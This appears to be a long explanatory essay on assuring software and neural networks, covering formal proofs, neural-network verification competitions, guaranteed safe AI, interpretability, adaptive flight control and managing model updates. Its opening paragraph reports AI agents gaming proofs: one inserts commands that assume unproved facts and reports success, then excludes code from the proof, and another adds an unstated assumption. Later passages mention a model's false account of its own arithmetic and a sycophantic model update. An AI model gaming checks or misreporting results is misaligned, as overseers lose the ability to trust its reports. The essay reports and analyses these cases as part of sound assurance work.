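When proofs took years to write, the people writing them spent that time thinking about what they were proving. An agent can now produce a proof in hours, and often writes the specification too. If it can't prove the program correct, it may find it easier to change what is being proved. One of Philipp's agents inserted commands telling the prover to assume whatever it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof. An agent working on xv6 added a new assumption to get past a function it couldn't prove correct because of a kernel bug. An automatic report of every assumption behind the theorem exposed the added one.

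*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that an organisation facing a release deadline may weaken a specification until its code passes. It recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to the code.

A specification can also be wrong without any cheating. At one stage, the xv6 theorem about surviving a crash was worthless because it assumed that the machine restarted with a brand-new disk. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

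Engineers can test a specification by trying to satisfy it with a program that is obviously wrong, such as the distance function that always returns zero. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. They can also run the verified program on inputs with known answers, or connect it to software that other people wrote. These two methods caught the FrodoKEM error and the swapped key formula.

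Another way to test a specification is to prove something useful from it. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich began the "hello world" proof, their specifications of the kernel's services were too weak to support it, and they had to strengthen them repeatedly. Hickey has agents restate each specification in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the simpler version. Someone who reads only the simpler version may miss part of what the proof established, but won't think it established more than it did.

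Comparing two independently written specifications can also expose mistakes in either one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built two verified checkers for each file format, and disagreements between them revealed errors that would have gone unnoticed. But both specifications can contain the same mistake, as redundant programs can. Reviewers in that project found defects in the published standards behind the specifications.

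None of these tests can supply a requirement that nobody thought of. MCAS on the 737 MAX behaved as specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have prevented either crash. Changing the specification would have required a better hazard analysis.

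## Can a neural network itself be proved safe or explained?

A neural network is a program whose code is simpler than a kernel's. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by stored numbers, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to each sum. The next layer does the same with the results. The xv6 proof could go function by function because somebody could state what each function was for, but nobody can do that for one stored number out of two million. A proof about a network therefore has to treat it as a large piece of arithmetic and show that the outputs stay within limits for every input in some range.

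### Writing a property down

A property of this kind consists of constraints on the inputs and outputs. The standard examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, the units that compute the individual sums. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible instructions. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. One property is that when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In the formal version, "straight ahead and approaching" becomes a range for each input, and the requirement on "clear of conflict" becomes a comparison between scores.

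A verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input within the ranges whose output breaks the rule. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the proof works. The most common fixed rule is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

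Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range through the calculation:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU turns it into something between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest conceivable y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose, because step 3 combines the first term's lowest value with the second term's highest, and these can't occur together. The first term is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when x₁ is 1.

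Better methods of bound propagation carry formulas through the network as well as ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of the second term gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2,

which is never below −1/2. This halves the gap without closing it. The rest of the gap comes from the bend in ReLU at zero, so the verifier splits the problem there:

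- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or less, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which cannot be negative.
- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which cannot be negative either.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample.

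### Why the cost can explode

Each split can double the number of cases. Thirty neurons that might be either on or off give about a billion combinations, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can avoid checking most of these because most neurons stay on or stay off over a small range of inputs, and because a verifier drops a case as soon as its bounds are good enough. Verifiers can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs makes only 32 boxes, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving all of their ranges would make far too many boxes to check.

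Better programming is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Logic puzzles in the same class can be rewritten as small networks, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve the puzzles quickly.

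### What the best tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. It had also won the year before, against six other tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

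The table gives the winner's 2026 results on some of the problems.

| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
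| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A proof of this kind gives engineers a good reason to believe that one particular kind of fault is absent, a reason they usually lack for unexplained components. But each proof covers a single decision by the network, and a near-collision involves a long series of decisions.

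Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. But each property was narrow, covering only whether limited changes to the pixels of a single photograph, in some cases to just one pixel, can alter the label. The vision transformers were much harder, even though they have fewer than 80,000 parameters. They use a simplified form of the architecture behind large language models, which includes operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly, so they are far from anything engineers would put into service.

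One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result should be treated with caution. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the images with easily found counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a false claim of proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

Verifiers are part of the trusted base, and they have faults too. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A tool can also give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches near the extreme ones, and can report that a property holds when it has only failed to find a violation. It got full marks on the taxiing problems.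 The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check, as Rocq checked the proof about xv6, but the organisers eventually want it to.

### Training a network to be provable

Designers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the errors on a set of example images. Certified training also calculates bounds on the outputs for a neighbourhood around each image, and penalises the network if the worst output within those bounds would give the wrong label.

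Engineers judge the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 kinds. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means each value may change by up to 8. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks that one of the organisers trained with recent methods.

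| Images and allowed change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

At 8/255, the network is wrong on about 43% of the unaltered images. For another 20% or so, its answer is right, but the verifier found a small change that would make it wrong. For about 1%, the verifier reached no result within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The remaining 35% have a proof that no such change exists.

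Making these networks provable greatly reduces their accuracy, since ordinary training gets well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. Even the best certified accuracy in the table leaves a third of the images without a guarantee, whereas the weakest level of assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby consider allows one failure in 1,000. The proofs also apply only to the neighbourhoods of particular test images. A designer who expects the same 35% on images the network processes in service is making a statistical inference, which depends on the same conditions as any inference from a track record.

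### What robustness leaves unsaid

Most of these image properties concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy excludes this case by also requiring the label to be correct, but that can't be checked for the images a car's camera takes on the road, because nobody labels them. Bloomfield and Rushby object that engineers care about accurate perception rather than robustness.

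The allowed changes are also much smaller than the ones that matter in service. In one set of competition problems, a camera pointed at objects in a room moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved that the label stays the same in 93 cases out of 100 and found counterexamples in six. The shadow that caused TaxiNet's error covered a large patch of the runway and changed each pixel there by far more than eight steps. The stickers that make a classifier mislabel a traffic sign do the same to part of the sign. A limit high enough to cover such changes would also allow images that show something else entirely, whose label ought to change.

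Engineers would like to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. The condition that the network reports a pedestrian is easy to write as a constraint on its output. The condition that the image shows one requires a formula over the pixel values that is true of every image with a pedestrian in it and false of all others. Nobody knows how to write that formula. If engineers had it, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network. Labelled photographs can't replace the formula, because a collection of them specifies the correct output only for the photographs it contains.

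The competition's object-detection problems avoid this difficulty by starting with an image in which the network already detects an object. The task is to determine whether it still detects the same object after a small change to the image. The problems therefore don't cover objects the network missed in the original image, such as a pedestrian. The winner proved 66 of 72. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that robustness guarantees had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. The competition result is a small step beyond that, because the images are 52 pixels square and the network is a cut-down version of a standard detector.

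Another set of problems concerns two small networks that classify questions to a chatbot, for example to recognise when somebody is asking whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers collected rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained their numbers, and required every point in the box to get the same classification. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. And the proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

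### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but if the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A large network adds up thousands of products for each neuron, and different processors may add them in different orders and so get different results.

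A property that holds in exact arithmetic by a tiny margin can therefore fail on the actual machine. This led to conflicting results in earlier competitions, which accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. One tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample, and the rules could treat both as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of standard software. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but does not determine the right answer in borderline cases.

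Rounding is easier to manage than the lack of a definition of a pedestrian. Designers can deal with most of the problem by proving a stronger property than they need, with a margin larger than any rounding error. A few tools account for rounding themselves. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Whether an aircraft stays on the pavement depends on much more than one calculation by one network. Some of the competition's problems come closer to addressing this by joining the network to a model of its surroundings. In the taxiing problems, a second network generates the image the camera would capture from a given offset and heading, and two further inputs vary the scene. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as its input instead of pixels, so the property can be stated without defining a runway image. The 59 proofs show that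 the controller's output stays close to the result of a simple formula over a range of positions, for every image the second network can generate. If that network cannot generate the aircraft's shadow, the proofs do not cover images that contain it.

Other problems also model the physical system. In one set, the verifier is given a controller, a model of how the system moves and its safety limits, and must determine whether the system can ever leave a safe region. The winner settled all 12 of these, half of them with proofs. In another set, the verifier must show that a controller keeps a drone stable, but the drone's motion is modeled by a small network trained to imitate it. The winner proved 68 of 80 properties, but these proofs apply to the network's approximation of the motion, not to the real drone's motion.

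Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to do something similar for far more capable systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

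Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed a £59 million programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, because nobody understands learned parts well enough to rule out faults in them. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, focuses on the world model. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only if those symbols describe the world accurately. Nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and even a perfect model would need starting measurements that nobody can take.

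One reply from the proposal's supporters is that the verifier does not need to analyse the network. The AI can produce a plan or a program together with a proof about it, and a much simpler program can check the proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI would make this practical, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The xv6 proof, which AI agents mostly wrote and a program checked, has since shown that they were right on this point, at least for software.

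Another reply is that a world model can be cautious without being exact. It can give ranges instead of single values, and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The guard in the example of the vehicle and the wall already worked this way, and its only drawback was that the vehicle braked a few metres earlier. But for the effects of a molecule on a human body, a range that reflected the real uncertainty would run from harmless to fatal, so the verifier would reject everything.

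Supporters can also choose a narrower specification, such as one that lets a laboratory machine make only molecules on an approved list. Proving that the machine meets this specification would require no biology. But safety would then depend on whoever approves the list, and the machine could not make anything new. The critics are therefore right about the most ambitious version of the proposal, but many useful properties can be proved without a model of the whole world, as supporters say. Now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty lies in the other two parts, the world model and the specification.

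Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with smaller environments. One approach is to train a network to act as a barrier function, the formula that marks the edge of a safe envelope, and then verify that the formula is valid. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that the computation this verification requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. They propose checking, while the system runs, only the region it is about to enter, and triggering a fallback if the check fails.

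In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. They consider direct verification of such models impractical for now. They propose having the model fill in an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relationships, and applying formal methods to the software that uses this description. Under this proposal, a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" should also supply the evidence, the place and time the report refers to, its uncertainty, and the conditions in which it is reliable.

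An engineer could turn this into a contract that, for example, assumes daylight and a clean camera, and guarantees that any pedestrian within 40 metres appears in the description within 0.2 seconds, with at most one miss in 10,000. A verifier could then prove that the car stops in time whenever the contract holds. This is a much better-defined problem than "drive safely", but engineers still have to establish the guarantee about pedestrians by testing. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors will get into the description, and they want engineers to treat it as a boundary to monitor, not as the truth.

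### What can looking inside a network add?

Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms how a network's internal mechanisms produce its outputs. If they could do this completely, engineers could examine the network like any other design. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

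One of the strongest results since then came from the AI company Anthropic in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a language model called Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers train a replacement for part of the network. It does the same job with millions of "features", each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme.
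2. For one particular prompt, they trace which features influenced which others on the way to the output.
3. They simplify the resulting diagram until a person can follow it.
4. They test the explanation by suppressing or swapping features in the original network and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, it answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a plausible story, because the explanation predicted the result of an experiment. The method also showed that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out its last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described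 the school method of carrying the one.

The researchers reported getting a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At best, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original network about half the time. To make a diagram match the original exactly on a given prompt, they had to add correction terms that nobody could interpret. The method also took as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step (its attention), and did not explain why it draws on them.

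Even a much better version of this method would not show that harmful behaviour is absent. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a million. A replacement that left this behaviour out could still match the network on 99.9999% of inputs. A match on half of inputs is far below that, and even a high average match would prove little, because the dangerous mechanism could lie in the part that the replacement gets wrong. Each diagram also explains only one prompt, so a thousand diagrams that show nothing harmful are only a sample, unless there is some further reason to think that the same mechanism operates everywhere.

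Interpretability is far more useful for showing that a fault is present than for showing that none is. One confirmed mechanism that produces a dangerous output is enough to reject a network or to decide which inputs to test next. After Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's errors to shadows, for example, they knew what the next set of training images should include.

Explanations can also make proofs shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), studied tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can establish the accuracy by trying them all. The researchers wanted much shorter proofs, based on an understanding of how the network finds the largest number. They constructed 102 kinds of proof and found that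 shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

This makes the quality of an explanation measurable. An explanation good enough for assurance should lead to a proof that is short enough to carry out and gives a bound tight enough to be useful. Even in these tiny networks, the main obstacle was the small irregularities that fitted no explanation. The proof had to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances added up from step to step until the bound was loose.

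## What happens when the component keeps changing?

A proof about a neural network or a record of failure-free tests holds only for one set of stored numbers. Aircraft designers dealt with numbers that change in use long before they had neural networks. A control setting that works well when an aircraft flies fast through dense air works badly in thin air, so in the 1950s engineers began building flight controls that adjusted their own settings. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early rule from 1958 that kept moving a setting in whichever direction reduced the error. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable if the adjustments lagged behind the measurements.

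The most important setting is usually the gain, which determines how far a controller moves the control surfaces in response to a given error. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and causes a larger error in the opposite direction.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that could climb above 350,000 feet, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, and return to dense air minutes later. One of the three X-15s had a self-adjusting control system, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. The designers therefore did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately. In a simulator, the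 system coped with changes that made the aircraft unflyable without it.

In flight, the gain was often wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could push it too low. It could also stay too high during re-entry, because it rose to its maximum in thin air and slack in the control linkages then hid the oscillation that should have brought it down. Large commands caused another problem, because the tail surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second. When the system reached its limits, the resulting signals could mask the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch was using all the movement available.

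The 65th flight with the MH-96, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Michael Adams. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft drifted off its heading as it climbed to 266,000 feet, descended at right angles to its flight path and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive but with a good chance of pulling out. The MH-96 then began to oscillate and did not reduce its gain as the air thickened. About 17 seconds later, the aircraft started to break up.

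The accident board concluded that Adams had let the heading drift through distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, puts less of the blame on the pilot. A motor in an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions began arcing about a minute after release, and Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted. Ground controllers had clear signs of trouble but kept telling him that all was well. The paper agrees that the MH-96 caused the break-up, but adds that it had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

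Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight, treating the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Their simulation reproduced the drift and the dive, but not the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure, and they conclude that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe. That claim is too strong because they base it on one assumed failure that the designers knew about in advance.

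The 64 earlier flights were weak evidence about the conditions that destroyed the aircraft, because they had rarely, if ever, combined very high gain, rapidly increasing air density and the violent motion that follows a spin.

### Stable in the model, unstable in practice

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs assumed the designer knew how many stages of delay lay between a command and its effect. No physical system meets this assumption, because real machines always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as a slight lag in a motor or the bending of a wing.

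The controllers they studied compare the system's output, y, with that of a reference model of the desired response. The difference is the error, e. In the simplest case, the controller changes its feedback gain K at the rate γey, where γ sets the speed of adaptation.

In their main simulated example, the modelled part of the system takes about a second to respond, and the part left out is roughly 15 times faster. According to the simplified model, every positive K is stable, and a larger K only makes the response quicker. If we include the missing part, a standard stability test on their equations requires

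229 + 458K < 31 × 259,

so K must stay below about 17. The simulations started at 0.65, which looks like a comfortable margin. A small, persistent disturbance can use it up as follows:

1. The disturbance, perhaps electrical hum, adds a wave a sin ωt to the measured output y. The same wave appears in e, because e is y minus the reference model's output.
2. The controller multiplies e by y. This includes the wave multiplied by itself, a² sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages a²/2. With a constant command, the other products average out to about zero.
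3. K therefore rises at an average rate of γa²/2, although the system does not need more gain.
4. For a long time, the output looks settled, because the system is still stable at the higher gain.
5. When K passes 17, the missing dynamics delay each correction by so much that it reinforces the error. The oscillation then grows without limit.

A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Halving the wave's height makes the drift four times slower, and Rohrs and colleagues found no frequency of disturbance that prevented it. Even a constant offset eventually made the system unstable. Commands could make the system unstable much faster. In simulation, one that included a wave of about 2.6 cycles per second did so within 20 seconds, while a slightly larger wave at half that frequency did no harm.

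The most direct remedy is to limit the parameter. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) uses a rule that slows the adaptation as the parameter approaches a chosen limit and stops it there. The paper proves that the system's signals then stay bounded for a class of missing dynamics that includes the 1985 example. The limit has to be high enough to control the system and low enough not to excite the missing dynamics, which in the example means below 17. Choosing it therefore still requires knowing roughly what the model leaves out. A bounded error may also still be too large for the task.

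Slower adaptation does not stop the drift, but it gives engineers more time to notice a problem, since halving γ halves the drift. Slower adaptation also makes the controller slower to respond to real changes, which would have been a serious drawback on the X-15.

Other remedies change the adaptation rule. With a dead zone, the controller ignores errors no larger than the expected noise. With leakage, it constantly pulls the gain back towards a safe value. If every second noise adds 0.1 to the gain and leakage removes 2% of it, the gain settles at 5, where the two balance. But even without noise, leakage pulls the gain away from the right value. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggests suspending adaptation when the signals contain too little information, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

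### Four kinds of change

A proof about an adaptive controller can remain valid when the controller's settings change, because it covers the rule that changes them. Other adaptive components change in ways that are harder to cover in advance.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning of control parameters | Tests at the old settings | A stability proof for every setting the rule can reach |
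| Learning in service | The test record, and proofs about the stored numbers | A guard's proof, and proofs about limits on the learning |
| Replacement by a new version | The old version's test record and proofs | The hazard analysis, and evidence about the developer's process |
| Memory or context kept by a deployed model | Tests that started with an empty memory | Proofs that cover anything the memory could contain |

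Learning in service is the hardest of these to assess statistically, because the component may change before anyone has tested it enough. If it updates itself after every 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on any version's failure probability can't be much below 3%. Herd and colleagues' separate failure records for each driving situation have the same problem, because learning can change the failure rate within a situation.

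A new version at least arrives at a definite moment, so engineers can test it before release. They can reuse the hazard analysis if the new version does the same job through the same connections. If it can send commands that the old one could not, the analyst has to work out when those commands would be unsafe.

Changes in memory are easier to overlook because they leave the numbers set during training unchanged. A language model that keeps notes from past conversations receives those notes as part of its input. If the notes record just 20 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million possible starting points, and a test with an empty memory covers only one. These changes are easy to reverse, though, because clearing the memory returns the model to the condition in which it was tested, as long as nothing else has changed.

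### Why a guard's proof can outlast the controller

The proof about the vehicle and the wall allowed for any command the controller might give, so it still holds when the controller changes. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (De Niz, 2020) accordingly recommends that, for a network that keeps learning, engineers verify an "enforcer" that replaces unsafe actions. They can analyse a network directly if its training has finished.

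The enforcer needs protection from the component it supervises. De Niz proposes a small, verified layer of software that prevents the component from accessing the enforcer's memory and controls the enforcer's timing. If the learning component has not produced a command by a deadline, the protected layer issues a safe one. This is particularly useful after an update, because a larger network may take longer to run and deliver a good command too late.

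Other changes can invalidate the guard's proof even if nobody touches the guard or the controller. Suppose a software update to the motor doubles the vehicle's maximum acceleration from 2 to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, with a check every 0.2 seconds, the guard still takes over at 12.86 metres from the wall, but it now needs to take over at 13.74. If it lets the controller act at 13 metres and the controller accelerates fully, the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.7 m/s. Worn brakes or a replacement distance sensor mounted in a slightly different place could have a similar effect. So could an update to a learned lane detector, if the guard uses its output.

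If an update makes the controller worse, the proof still holds but the guard intervenes more often, so engineers should measure the intervention rate again after every update.

It helps to write these assumptions down. Zheng and colleagues would give the contract for a learned component a version number and update it along with the model, its training data and the experience gained in service. Anyone who checked the motor update in the example against the contract would then find that it conflicts with a written limit on acceleration.

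### When a system shapes its own training data

Adaptive controllers learn from signals that their own actions help produce. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that such a controller must both control the system and disturb it enough to learn how it responds, and that these tasks can conflict. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that too much emphasis on either task can spoil the other, and that the same conflict occurs in machine learning, where it is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

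A learned taxiing system that works well, keeping the aircraft within half a metre of the centreline, collects nearly all its images from that narrow strip. If a designer retrained the network only on these images, the new version might be better near the centreline but worse at recovering from 5 metres away. Tests on the same images would show only the improvement.

When doctors act on an accurate prediction, they can make it look wrong. Suppose a program flags 1,000 hospital patients as likely to deteriorate, and 400 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent 300 of these cases. The records show that only 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so a new version trained on those records would estimate the risk for such patients at 10% instead of 40%. If it stops flagging them, they may lose the treatment that made their risk look low. Designers can reduce the problem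 by recording who received treatment, but they still have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Approval from users can be misleading training data too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

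### Updates that make things worse

A regression is a failure that an update introduces in something that used to work. An improvement in the average can hide regressions. Suppose an old version gets 1,000 out of 100,000 cases wrong and a new one gets 800 wrong, with 400 errors in common. The new version fixes 600 errors but makes 400 new ones, in cases where users and the rest of the system had come to rely on a correct answer.

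A system can regress even when its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

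Retesting should cover the whole system that people will use, including the servers, the instructions given to the model and any stored memory. It should also compare the old and new versions case by case. Rerunning every case that failed before is worthwhile but not enough, because the new version may fail in cases nobody has tested.

### Managing change

The simplest policy is to freeze the component before approval, as European aviation regulators have so far expected for learned parts. Freezing keeps the evidence about the component valid, but it also preserves the component's faults, and the world around it continues to change. For example, a pedestrian detector frozen before electric scooters became common would be less adequate now. Most developers therefore release new versions from time to time and test each one.

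Engineers can begin by running a new version in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but its outputs have no effect. Herd and colleagues describe this as a way to collect evidence from the field without affecting safety. It works well for a detector, because its answers can be compared with what was really there. It is less informative about a controller. If a new steering program had been driving, the car would soon have been somewhere else, so engineers can't see from shadow mode how the program would have handled the situations its own steering created.

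In a staged release, the new version is installed on a small part of the fleet first. Suppose 10,000 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, and an update raises the rate of serious incidents from one in 100,000 hours to one in 10,000. If every vehicle gets the update, there will be about ten incidents a day. If only 1% get it, those vehicles will have about one every ten days. This greatly limits the harm, but it takes about a month to see three incidents, and a developer that releases a new version every week would have replaced this one long before then.

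Regulators can also approve changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks for three parts:

- A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
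- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release procedure.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a program that finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The plan could require each version to find at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed set of scans, with no significant loss for any group of patients. Using the same program to diagnose a different disease would require a separate application.

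This moves part of the approval from the component to the procedure that changes it, much as a proof about an adaptive controller covers the adjustment rule. It suits periodic retraining, which leaves time to run the tests. The guidance also allows automatic updates, but the manufacturer must still say in advance what may change and how it will check the result, which is difficult when the component could learn almost anything.

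The pass marks need care because errors can accumulate over many updates. If a version that is worse than required has a 5% chance of passing the test, and a manufacturer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. A rule that lets each version be one percentage point worse than the last would permit a loss of ten points in ten updates, so the plan should compare every version with the original. US law prevents a similar decline from one product to another. A manufacturer seeking approval for a device as equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one later changed under a plan.

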